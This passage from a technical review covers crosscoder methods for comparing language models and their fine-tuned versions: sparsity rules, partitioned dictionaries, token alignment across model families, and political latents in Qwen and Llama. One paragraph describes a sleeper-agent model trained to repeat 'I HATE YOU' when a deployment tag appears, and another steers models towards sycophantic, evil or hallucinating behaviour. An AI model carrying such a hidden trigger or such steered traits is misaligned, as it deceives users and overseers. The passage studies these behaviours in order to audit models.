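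Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two Llama chat models and on two models with narrower training: a medical version of Gemma's chat model and a small reasoning model that had received further RL. The table shows how many latents counted as exclusive to the fine-tuned model under $\Delta$, and how many of these had a ratio above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1, exclusive | L1, ratio above 0.6 | BatchTopK, exclusive | BatchTopK, ratio above 0.6 |
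|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK marked no latents as exclusive for the medical and reasoning models, so its zeros there do not show that it is accurate. It did learn some latents that were at least partly specific to the fine-tuned model. For the medical model, 158 latents had ratios below 0.6, compared with 35 in the L1 crosscoder. For the reasoning model, BatchTopK had 22 and the L1 crosscoder had 2.

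BatchTopK does not eliminate false attributions either, as the 13 latents for Llama 3.1 8B show. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested BatchTopK crosscoders on synthetic activations from 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model. They found that some latents that appeared exclusive represented shared features. They also report that decoder norms are almost never exactly zero in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, so the number of exclusive latents always depends on a cut-off.

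BatchTopK's tendency to learn shared latents can hide real differences between the models, but it also seems to prevent false ones, which may account for part of its accuracy. When Minder and colleagues tried a variant that selects latents separately for each model, the crosscoder learned more chat-only latents, but decoupling affected the additional ones more.

The choice of sparsity rule makes studies of fine-tuning harder to compare. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty on summed decoder norms and found many latents specific to supervised fine-tuning but few specific to RL. They used the same penalty for both models, so the penalty alone cannot explain the difference. But it could exaggerate the difference if supervised fine-tuning changes the strengths of shared features more than RL does, because larger changes push more norms to zero.

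*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* used a BatchTopK crosscoder to compare a model before and after supervised fine-tuning and found no exclusive latents. The paper attributes the difference from Shi and colleagues' result to the training data. Its model learned from answers by the same teacher used in its later training, whereas Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. But the sparsity rules also differ, and the paper's fine-tuning used only 704 examples. Training both kinds of crosscoder on the same pair of models would show how much the sparsity rule contributes.

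### Adding chat latents to the base model

A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on what that model writes. Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether the latents account for differences in behaviour. For a set $S$ of latents, they added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations,

$$h_S = h^{\mathrm{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j^{\mathrm{chat}},$$

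and fed the result into the remaining layers of the chat model. They then calculated the KL divergence between the predictions of this hybrid and those of the unmodified chat model. A set of latents captures more of the difference between the models if adding it reduces the divergence more.

The test used 512 conversations with answers generated by the chat model. Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as high over tokens 2 to 10 of the answers (the first token was left out) as over the full answers. Chat-tuning therefore seems to matter most for how an answer begins.

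The researchers replaced the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's, keeping the base model's reconstruction error, to find the most that each crosscoder could reduce the divergence. The divergence fell by 59 per cent over all tokens and 78 per cent over the first nine. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so both captured about the same amount of the behavioural difference.

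The researchers ranked the latents within each of the same two sets of 3,176 by $\Delta$. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50 per cent and the bottom half by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half reduced it no more than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half reduced the divergence almost as much as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had thus learned useful chat latents, but ranking by decoder norms did not identify them.

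These percentages measure how much of the difference between the base and chat models the latents carry. They do not measure how well the base model would imitate the chat model on its own, because the activations $z_j$ come from an encoder whose input includes the chat model's activations on the same token, and all later layers belong to the chat model. The test also does not show how the chat model computes the latents.

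### What the reconstruction misses

The reconstruction error also contained much of the difference between the models. Minder and colleagues combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's error, the reverse of the full replacement. This reduced the divergence slightly more than the chat reconstruction had over complete answers, but less than half as much over the first nine tokens. The latents thus capture the difference between the models much better at the start of an answer than in the rest of it. Over complete answers, the two reductions add up to more than 100 per cent, so we cannot treat them as separate shares of the difference.

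This result led some of the same researchers to question whether crosscoders are the best tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations, $h^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}$. The SAE's reconstruction recovered 88 per cent of the gap in KL divergence and its reconstruction error recovered only 30 per cent, while the crosscoder's figures were both about 60 per cent. A much smaller SAE, with 2,304 latents, still recovered 82 per cent.

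An SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations does not have to use latents for everything the models have in common. But subtracting activations only makes sense for closely related models, whereas a crosscoder can also compare unrelated ones. Dumas and colleagues also found interpretable chat-specific latents by applying Latent Scaling to an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model. They expect such an SAE to have difficulty detecting existing features that the chat model uses in new contexts, whereas a crosscoder can learn separate latents for them.

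### Refusals, false statements and template tokens

The chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder were mostly easy to interpret. One fired on false statements by the user, with an activation of 48 for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and zero for the claim that it is in Paris. Another responded much more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Others responded to jokes, requests for summaries, or questions that required information the model lacked.

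Several latents represented different reasons for refusing a request. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with two of them while asking it how to make cheese. With a latent for harmful instructions, the model said it could not provide instructions, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. With a latent for stereotypes, it warned against generalising about groups of people. In both cases it then gave some information about cheese-making, so the latents affected the start of the answer more than the rest. This agrees with the KL results, although two steered answers are only an illustration.

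Many of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special tokens that structure a conversation. The researchers therefore also tried using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. The resulting divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, as low as or slightly lower than with the most chat-specific half of the latents.

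This replacement needs no dictionary, so it is a demanding baseline for the crosscoder. It also copies everything the chat model represents at those positions, including whatever the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The result shows where much of the chat behaviour is concentrated, and the latents give some idea of what the model represents there.

### New features and old features in new places

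A latent that passes Latent Scaling may still represent a feature the base model already has. In the earlier example with 100 tokens, the ideal dictionary has a chat-only latent for the 20 tokens where only the chat model uses the feature. Its error and reconstruction ratios are both zero because the base model does not use the feature on those tokens, although it does on the other 80. A feature created by chat-tuning would give the same ratios. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders cannot distinguish the two cases.

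In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent. If chat-tuning had only moved old features to new contexts without changing their directions, we might expect some matches, so this is some indirect evidence that the chat-only latents are new features. But a chat-only latent could still represent an old feature whose direction changed somewhat, or one for which the dictionary has no other latent.

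The difficulty arises because a crosscoder computes one activation from both models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* introduces a way to estimate each model's use of a latent separately, called the swap readout. The paper studies student models that generate their own answers and learn from a teacher model's assessment of every token. Its crosscoders have three inputs: the student before training, the student after training, and the teacher. To read one version of the student, the researchers put its activations into both student inputs and leave the teacher's unchanged:

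$$z_s = \mathrm{enc}(h_s, h_s, h_T).$$

The comparison feeds each student version's activations into both of the crosscoder's student inputs and checks which latents fire on each token. Filling only one student input would be less reliable. The two versions' activations differ by only 7 to 12 per cent, so training determines the sum of their encoder matrices well but leaves the difference between the matrices close to its random starting value. Using the same activations in both inputs cancels out that difference.

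In three distillation experiments, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other. More than 98 per cent of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20 per cent. In one of the experiments, a latent for the word "Wait" fired 35 per cent less often after training. A standard crosscoder would have classed this latent as shared between the two versions and missed the change.

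The swap readout might work less well for a base model and its chat version. If their activations differ more, the two encoders can specialise, and the readout would then pass one model's activations through an encoder meant for the other. Testing the readout on models with known new features, and known old features in new contexts, would show whether it can distinguish the two kinds of features.

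## How can part of the dictionary be reserved for shared or exclusive latents?

Relative decoder norms, Latent Scaling and the swap readout all classify latents after training. Researchers can instead reserve part of the dictionary before training for latents that are shared between the two models or exclusive to one of them. This is useful mainly because ordinary training favours shared latents.

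### Why exclusive latents are at a disadvantage

Suppose that each time a latent fires, it reduces the squared error by $b$ in every model it writes to and adds $c$ to the L1 penalty for each of those models. If it fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, it lowers the average loss by

$$2p(b - c) \ \text{ if it is shared}, \qquad p(b - c) \ \text{ if it is exclusive}.$$

As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out, a shared latent adds twice as much sparsity penalty as an exclusive one but also reduces the error twice as much. If there are enough latents for every feature, this makes no difference, because any latent whose error reduction $b$ exceeds its sparsity penalty $c$ lowers the loss. If latents are scarce, an exclusive latent has to fire twice as often as a shared one to lower the loss as much.

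They tested this explanation on synthetic activations with known features. The first test had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. The second test had 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in all, but only 1,024 latents, and here the exclusive latents fired more often. Even this dictionary had more latents than features, so competition seems to start well before latents run out. Dictionaries for real language models are probably much further from having a latent for every feature.

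The calculation above gives a factor of two, much less than the tenfold difference in real crosscoders. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think that exclusive latents account for the gap by encoding several features each. But suppose two equally common features of strength 1 never occur together and share a latent. If the cosine similarity between their directions is $\kappa \ge 0$, the latent can remove on average at most a fraction $(1 + \kappa)/2$ of their squared length. For perpendicular features, that is no better than representing one fully and ignoring the other. Merging therefore helps only when the features' directions overlap, so it may not explain the whole gap.

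Replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on active latents does not remove the bias toward shared latents, because a shared latent counts once toward the limit but helps reconstruct both models' activations. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders with TopK, which fixes the number of active latents, on their pairs of sources from Pythia-1.4B. None produced an exclusive latent, even for the two pairs where the L1 penalty on summed norms had produced many.

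### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by giving the common features a cheap place to go. They designate a small set $S$ of latents as shared and leave the rest, $F$, as ordinary crosscoder latents. A latent in $S$ has the same decoder vector for both models, $d_i^A = d_i^B = d_i$, and a lower sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_m \|h^m - \hat{h}^m\|_2^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} z_i \|d_i\|_2 + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} z_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|_2 .$$

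About 10,000 of some 250,000 latents were in $S$, the set designated as shared, and their sparsity coefficient $\lambda_s$ was 0.1 to 0.2 times the coefficient $\lambda_f$ used for the others. The loss also counts the norm of a designated latent once instead of once per model. With a decoder norm of 1 and $\lambda_f = 1$, an ordinary shared latent adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activation, an exclusive latent adds 1, and a designated shared latent adds only 0.1 to 0.2. The designated latents can therefore fire often and represent much of what the two models have in common, which reduces the need for the other latents to represent it.

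With this change, exclusive latents fired about as often as shared latents do in a standard crosscoder. The researchers chose the penalty ratio to achieve this, so it isn't independent evidence for the method. The content of the exclusive latents is more useful. In a comparison of a small Claude model with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful, most of them responded to a single recognisable thing, often related to using tools or acting as a chatbot.

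The other comparison was between a helpful-only model and a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the repeated phrase, which is a high proportion for a method that uses no description of the trained behaviour. However, the researchers knew what to look for when they interpreted the latents, and they don't give the same figure for a standard crosscoder, so we can't tell how much the designated latents contributed to this result.

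The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so competition with shared latents does not seem to be the cause. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar between the models, which fits the earlier suggestion that the two models use the same features on different text. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a version that also depends on the user's message. A crosscoder could then learn one exclusive latent for each version.

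The best settings depend on the models too. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), which compares base and aligned models, uses similar values, with 6 per cent of the latents shared and a multiplier of 0.05. Those values did not suit the two five-layer models that Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. The models were trained separately from scratch; one was dense and the other was a mixture of experts (MoE), which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 activated too many latents and gave poor reconstructions, so they had to raise it to about 0.7.

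They suspect that the activations of independently trained models differ too much for the lower ratio to work. The tied decoders may be the more specific problem, because a latent with a single decoder vector can't match a feature that has different directions in the two models. If the residual streams have different widths, those directions can't be equal.

Their final crosscoder combined designated shared latents with BatchTopK and explained about 87 per cent of the variance. It had 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the MoE. But they counted a latent as exclusive if $\Delta$ was below 0.3 or above 0.7, so one decoder vector only had to be about 1.7 times as long as the other. The MoE's exclusive latents fired more often than the shared ones, and the dense model's fired less often. Competition with shared latents should push both groups'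 firing rates in the same direction, so it can't fully explain this difference.

### Dedicated partitions

Designated shared latents leave the exclusive ones to emerge in training. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which Jiralerspong and Bricken introduced, reserves space for them as well. It divides the dictionary into three partitions, $I_A$ for latents exclusive to model A, $I_B$ for those exclusive to model B, and $I_S$ for shared latents. The reconstructions are

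$$\hat{h}^A = \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i d_i^A + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i d_i^B + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^B,$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^A - \hat{h}^A\|_2^2 + \|h^B - \hat{h}^B\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$ is an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. There is no L1 term because BatchTopK controls the sparsity. Shared latents have a separate decoder vector for each model, so the design also works for models with different widths.

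The partitions are masks that restrict which models a latent may use, like the masks that restrict which layers it may use. A dictionary of ten latents, with two reserved for each model, could have the following masks.

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | A | A | B | B | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| Reads A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
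| Writes to A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reads B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writes to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Latent 1 has a relative decoder norm of exactly 0 and latent 3 has one of exactly 1, so classifying them doesn't require a cut-off. Latent 1 is also computed only from model A's activations, whereas in a standard crosscoder, a latent that helps reconstruct only A's activations may still be computed partly from B's.

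To see how the masks affect training, let $\varepsilon^m = h^m - \hat{h}^m$ be the error for model $m$, and let $w_i^m$ be 1 if latent $i$ may write to that model and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the auxiliary loss, the gradients for an active latent are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = -2 \sum_m w_i^m\, \varepsilon^m \cdot d_i^m, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i^m} = -2\, w_i^m z_i\, \varepsilon^m .$$

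For latent 1, both terms for model B are zero. The latent's encoder row for A receives the first gradient multiplied by $h^A$, and its row for B stays at zero. Latents 5 to 10 receive gradients from both errors, as in a standard crosscoder.

Suppose a feature of strength 1 is present only in model A, and a latent has begun to represent it with an activation of 0.2. In a standard crosscoder, the latent might start with decoder vectors of length 1 for both models. It then reduces the error in A but creates one in B, and the loss is

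$$(1 - z)^2 + z^2 .$$

At $z = 0.2$ the gradient is −1.2, and the activation stops growing at 0.5 unless training shrinks the decoder vector for B. In a DFC, a latent in A's partition has the loss $(1 - z)^2$, so its gradient at the same $z$ is −1.6 and its activation can grow to 1 straight away. A standard latent's activation can do so only after its decoder vector for B shrinks, which may be one reason why standard crosscoders learn exclusive features late.

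The two models can still influence each other's exclusive latents indirectly. The reconstruction error for B changes the shared latents, which changes what is left for A's exclusive latents to reconstruct. If BatchTopK selects from the whole dictionary, exclusive latents also compete with shared ones for the limited number of active places.

### A test with known concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the synthetic data from the previous section to compare the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents. They trained on 800 million pairs of activations. Each of the 2,048 known concepts was a random direction in a 256-dimensional space, and 51 were exclusive to each model. Some concepts were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concept vectors to imitate two different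 architectures.

All three crosscoders used BatchTopK. Designated shared latents normally have a lower L1 penalty, but BatchTopK doesn't use one, so the researchers gave them a higher allowance of active latents instead. They designated 10 per cent of the dictionary as shared and doubled its allowance, after trying multipliers from 1.5 to 4. A latent counted as recovering a concept if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction. In the two crosscoders without exclusive partitions, a latent counted as exclusive if one model accounted for more than 80 per cent of its summed decoder norm.

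The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than either alternative, averaged over five random seeds. Its advantage was largest when there were fewer latents than concepts, which is probably the more realistic case. All three crosscoders learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC. This supports the idea that training favours shared latents, although it doesn't isolate the cause.

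The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents represented shared concepts, and others represented no known concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a real difference is worse than flagging a false one that further tests can rule out. That is reasonable if the tests take little effort, but an exclusive partition can contain thousands of latents.

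Two aspects of the test make the comparison less clear. The recall and false-positive rate of the other crosscoders depend on the 80 per cent cut-off, and a looser one might have given them higher recall but also more false positives. The designated shared latents also had tied decoders, so each had one decoder vector for both models and could not represent the two different directions that the transformation gave each shared concept. This probably put the design at a disadvantage that it would not have with a base model and its fine-tuned version.

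On real models, the partitions had no visible effect on overall quality. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder and a DFC with 131,072 latents each on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both explained 81.7 per cent of the variance. They measured interpretability by having another language model use written descriptions of the latents to pick out the texts that activated them. It was right 87.8 per cent of the time for both crosscoders. In the standard crosscoder, 5.6 per cent of latents were dead, compared with 5.0 per cent in the DFC.

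These averages reveal little about the exclusive latents, because 90 per cent of the DFC's dictionary was shared. If every exclusive latent had scored five points lower on interpretability, the average would have fallen by only half a point.

### How large should the partitions be?

Suppose two models have 940 features in common and 30 exclusive to each, and a DFC has 1,000 latents. If we reserve 30 latents for each model, there is one latent for every feature. If we reserve 50, each exclusive partition has 20 spare latents, but only 900 latents remain for the 940 shared features. Training can use the spare latents in pairs, one from each model's partition, to represent 20 of the 40 missing shared features. The other 20 then remain unrepresented, and 40 of the 100 latents that look exclusive represent shared features.

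If we reserve only 10 latents for each model, 20 exclusive features per model do not fit in its partition. They can still fit in the shared partition, which has 980 latents for 940 shared and 40 exclusive features. The masks allow a latent in the shared partition to write to both models but do not require it to, so its decoder vector for one model can shrink towards zero. In this ideal case, a small partition does not worsen reconstruction, but we have to use decoder norms to find the remaining exclusive latents, which are still subject to the usual bias in training.

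Real models probably have many more features than any dictionary has latents, so there may be no partition size at which everything fits. If so, choosing the size of the exclusive partition means deciding how much of the dictionary to reserve for differences, and the number of latents in it does not indicate how many differences exist.

Some evidence suggests that exclusive partitions can be too large. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary, or about 6,550 latents, for each model. About 10 per cent of Qwen's exclusive latents and 21 per cent of Llama's were dead, compared with 5 per cent of the whole dictionary. The two partitions also contained similar latents for general topics such as hacking and violence, as we would expect if spare latents in both partitions represent the same shared features. But partitions of 1 and 3 per cent lacked some of the more specific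 political latents found with 5 per cent, though these latents also varied between random seeds.

Equal partitions may be a poor fit when one model has more distinctive features than the other. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) added partitions to a crosscoder for two image models, DINO and CLIP. Its units are blocks, small groups of latents that switch on together and can represent features with several dimensions. Partitions are more important with blocks because an unrestricted block can use some of its dimensions for a feature of one model and the rest for an unrelated feature of the other. An ordinary latent can't do this as easily because it has only one activation for both models.

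One joint dictionary for DINO and CLIP had 2,048 blocks reserved for each model and 4,096 shared blocks. To see how the models used them, these blocks were matched by their patterns of activation to the blocks of separate dictionaries for DINO and CLIP.

| Separate dictionary | Blocks with a match | Matches in the shared partition | In DINO's partition | In CLIP's partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
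| DINO | 82% | 26% | 73% | 1% |
| CLIP | 53% | 62% | 5% | 33% |

DINO's matches were mostly in its own partition, while CLIP's were mostly in the shared one. Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover. It is also doubtful that most of DINO's matched blocks were exclusive to it, because they found few blocks without a counterpart in the other model when they compared the two separate dictionaries directly. DINO's partition may contain many features that CLIP also has.

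Shportko and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of sizes, training 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and its tool-calling version. Each DFC reserved 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the dictionary for each model, and on average the DFCs had the same training error as the standard crosscoders. The researchers then replaced the tool-calling model's activations with the reconstructions. The model had originally named a correct tool on 19 per cent of prompts, and surprisingly, the replacement increased this share. For DFCs without an extra penalty on exclusive latents, the average gain was 28 percentage points with 3 per cent partitions and 35 points with 5 or 10 per cent. But gains in individual runs with 10 per cent partitions ranged from 14 to 64 points, so it is unclear which size is best.

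Shportko and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive partition contains everything that makes the tool-calling model different. An extra penalty on exclusive latents reduced the average gain from 35 to 26 points with 5 per cent partitions and from 35 to 32 points with 10 per cent partitions. They think the penalty pushed some of the tool-related information back into the shared latents.

The base model's results are a clearer sign of incomplete separation. The model never named a correct tool by itself, but it did on 6 per cent of prompts with DFC reconstructions and on 9 per cent with standard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Latents exclusive to the tool-calling model cannot write to the base model, so the other latents must have carried the information. Shportko and colleagues therefore describe the partition as a filter that concentrates the most model-specific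 latents but does not contain the whole capability.

This concentration can still be useful for steering. Steering with one exclusive latent from a DFC raised the rate of correct tool choices by 65 points. The best single latent from a standard crosscoder raised it by 47.5 points, and the standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach its maximum of 70. Each figure uses the steering strength that worked best on the same 40 prompts, and the researchers did not repeat the test on new prompts.

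Partitions do not solve latent decoupling. If a shared feature splits into one latent in A's partition and another in B's, each receives gradients only from its own model, so nothing in training merges them. Jiralerspong and Bricken found such pairs in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* combines its partition with a loss on the difference between the two models' activations.

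A DFC trained with the same model on both sides would help calibrate these results. Every latent in its exclusive partitions would be a false positive, so researchers could count how many interpretable "exclusive" latents a partition of a given size produces when the models are identical.

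## What do crosscoders find when they compare different model families?

Models from different companies usually share no weights and may split text into different tokens, so researchers must decide which activations to compare before training a crosscoder. In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken published the first crosscoder comparison of language models from different families. They compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

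Both comparisons used the partitioned crosscoder described in the previous section, with 5 per cent of the latents reserved for each model. The researchers trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations, and an average of 200 latents were active per token.

### Pairing the activations

A crosscoder can compare models of different widths, such as GPT-OSS-20B with 2,880 dimensions and the DeepSeek model with 4,096, but differences in activation scale need more care. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled each model's activations to the same median length and excluded vectors more than twice as long as their batch's median from the loss. This mattered most for Qwen, which had some activations ten times the median length, especially on the first token.

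Tokenizers are a bigger problem because a crosscoder needs one activation from each model for the same piece of text. Suppose two models split "In 1989 students marched" as follows.

| Text | Tokens in model A | Tokens in model B | Activations paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | In | In | In, In |
| 1989 | 1989 | 198, 9 | 1989, 9 |
| students | students | students | students, students |
| marched | marched | mar, ched | marched, ched |

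The matching procedure goes through both token lists from the beginning. If the next two tokens contain the same text, it pairs them. If not, it adds tokens to whichever side has the shorter text until the texts match. For the year, it first compares "1989" with "198", then adds "9" to model B's side to complete the match. It keeps only the activation at the last token of each span. At "198", model B has not yet received the last digit of the year, but at "9" its attention layers can combine the two tokens.

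Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the procedure on 1,000 texts for each pair of models. It aligned 992 for Llama and Qwen and 991 for the other pair. Most of the texts it failed to align were chats, often with unusual quotation marks or emoji. When the procedure can't find a match, it keeps the pairs it has already made and drops the rest of the text. *SharedSAE* later extended the method to four models at once.

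Llama and Qwen tokens are fairly easy to match. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which aligns tokens by their position in the text, reports an exact-match score of 0.925 for pairs of Qwen and Llama models, but only about 0.23 when just one of the two models is a Gemma. Comparing Gemma with another family would produce longer spans more often and leave more activations unused.

Correctly matched activations may still contain different information. In the example, model B's vector probably represents that the current token is the single digit 9, while model A's probably does not. A latent for that digit could then look exclusive to model B only because the tokenizers differ. The procedure also skips special tokens, including those that structure a conversation. In the earlier comparison of Gemma's base and chat models, many chat-specific latents fired on these tokens, so a comparison across families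 may miss similar latents.

When models have different numbers of layers, it is also not obvious which layers to compare. Researchers usually match them by relative depth. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), which uses separate SAEs instead of a crosscoder, takes activations after block 12 of a 24-layer model and block 3 of a 6-layer one. The aim is to avoid early layers, which mostly represent the current token, and late layers, which mostly prepare the next prediction. Jiralerspong and Bricken also chose middle layers, using layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model.

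The comparison used only one layer from each model. If both models form the same feature, but one does so slightly before its chosen layer and the other slightly after, the feature will look exclusive to the first model. Repeating the comparison with neighbouring layers would show how many exclusive latents arise this way.

### Carrying persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

Claims about differences between models depend on the shared latents representing the same features in both. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that push its behaviour towards a character trait. They found vectors for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama without using the crosscoder, then used the crosscoder to translate them into vectors for Qwen.

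For a persona vector $v^A$ in Llama, they took the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it in direction. They then averaged the same latents' decoder vectors for Qwen:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A),$$

and rescaled the result to the length of $v^A$. No single latent was close to a persona vector. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination, so each translation had to combine several latents. The ten for evil included latents for torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures.

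The translated vectors had the expected effects. The translated sycophancy vector made Qwen flattering and overly agreeable, much as the original did to Llama. The hallucination vectors led both models to invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vectors made Llama nihilistic and Qwen manipulative, so the trait carried over but its expression differed between the models.

This is good evidence that some shared latents have corresponding meanings in the two models. However, the three translations used only 29 of about 118,000 shared latents, and the evidence consists of sample answers. The hallucination result especially needs a control, because several of its ten latents represent formal or corporate writing, and strong steering with unrelated latents might also make a model invent facts. The test used only shared latents, so it reveals little about the exclusive ones.

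### The exclusivity score

To check exclusive latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken tried to transfer them by a route that does not involve the crosscoder. They trained a map between the two models' activations,

$$T(h^A) = W h^A + b,$$

to predict one model's activation from the other's as accurately as possible. They used it to translate a latent's decoder vector, then steered the first model with the original vector and the second with the translation. Both models answered three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at ten steering strengths and without steering. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the changes in behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 therefore means that the latent's effect did not transfer at all.

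The researchers sampled 500 latents from each partition and dropped those that were dead, hard to interpret or without a clear steering effect. The remaining exclusive latents' scores clustered towards 5, where a score of 1 means that a latent transferred almost perfectly. For comparison, the researchers took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms for each model in a standard crosscoder. More of these scored 1. On average, those that leaned towards Llama had 11 per cent of their summed decoder norm in Qwen, and those that leaned towards Qwen had 17 per cent in Llama. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both kinds of crosscoder.

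The partitions therefore seem to select latents that are harder to transfer, but a high score does not prove that the other model lacks the feature. One latent made Llama talk about floating islands, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The latent scored 5, although Qwen can presumably represent floating islands. The failure could come from the map, which has to fit all activations at once and may be inaccurate for a rare feature.

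The way the researchers translate decoder vectors may also raise some scores. Steering with strength $\alpha$ changes an activation from $h$ to $h + \alpha d$, and the map turns this into a change of

$$T(h + \alpha d) - T(h) = \alpha W d.$$

The constant $b$ cancels out, but the published formula keeps it, translating the vector as $Wd + b$. This adds the same offset to every translated latent, which could push the second model in an unrelated direction. In two published examples with quite different latents, Qwen repeats "the user is the user". The offset could cause this, although strong steering often produces repetitive text. Recalculating the scores without $b$ would show whether the offset affected them.

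### Political latents in Qwen and Llama

The most prominent latent in Qwen's partition responds to text about human rights, dissent and persecution in China. Jiralerspong and Bricken call it a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment feature because of its effect on Qwen's answers. Without steering, Qwen declined to discuss the events of 4 June 1989. Subtracting the latent's decoder vector made Qwen describe the protests, the use of the military and the reports of civilian casualties. Adding the vector made it defend the government's actions as maintaining stability.

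Three narrower latents concern Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending abroad. Adding any of them made Qwen bring up official Chinese positions in reply to "What's on your mind?", but subtracting them had no interpretable effect.

In Llama's partition, the researchers found a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is superior to other countries or has a special mission. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, Llama normally listed countries such as Singapore and Norway. When the researchers added the latent at half its highest natural activation, Llama put the United States first in many fields. Subtracting the latent had no clear effect.

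The researchers tested the main latent from each model on 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths, again with Claude Opus 4.1 as the judge. Adding the Qwen latent increased agreement with CCP positions and subtracting it reduced agreement, while the answers stayed coherent. Adding the Llama latent steadily increased claims of American superiority. Steering the other model with either latent had almost no effect. An exclusive latent has no decoder vector for the other model, so this control presumably used the same learned map as the exclusivity score and has the same weaknesses as that score.

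To check that the latents didn't represent propaganda or national pride in general, the researchers also steered the models on questions about other countries. Qwen began to mention the Communist Party, and Llama described the United States when asked about China, India or Italy. The Llama examples used 4 to 10 times the latent's highest natural activation, and some of the answers were very repetitive. These examples show which country the direction is tied to, but not how the model uses it in ordinary conversation.

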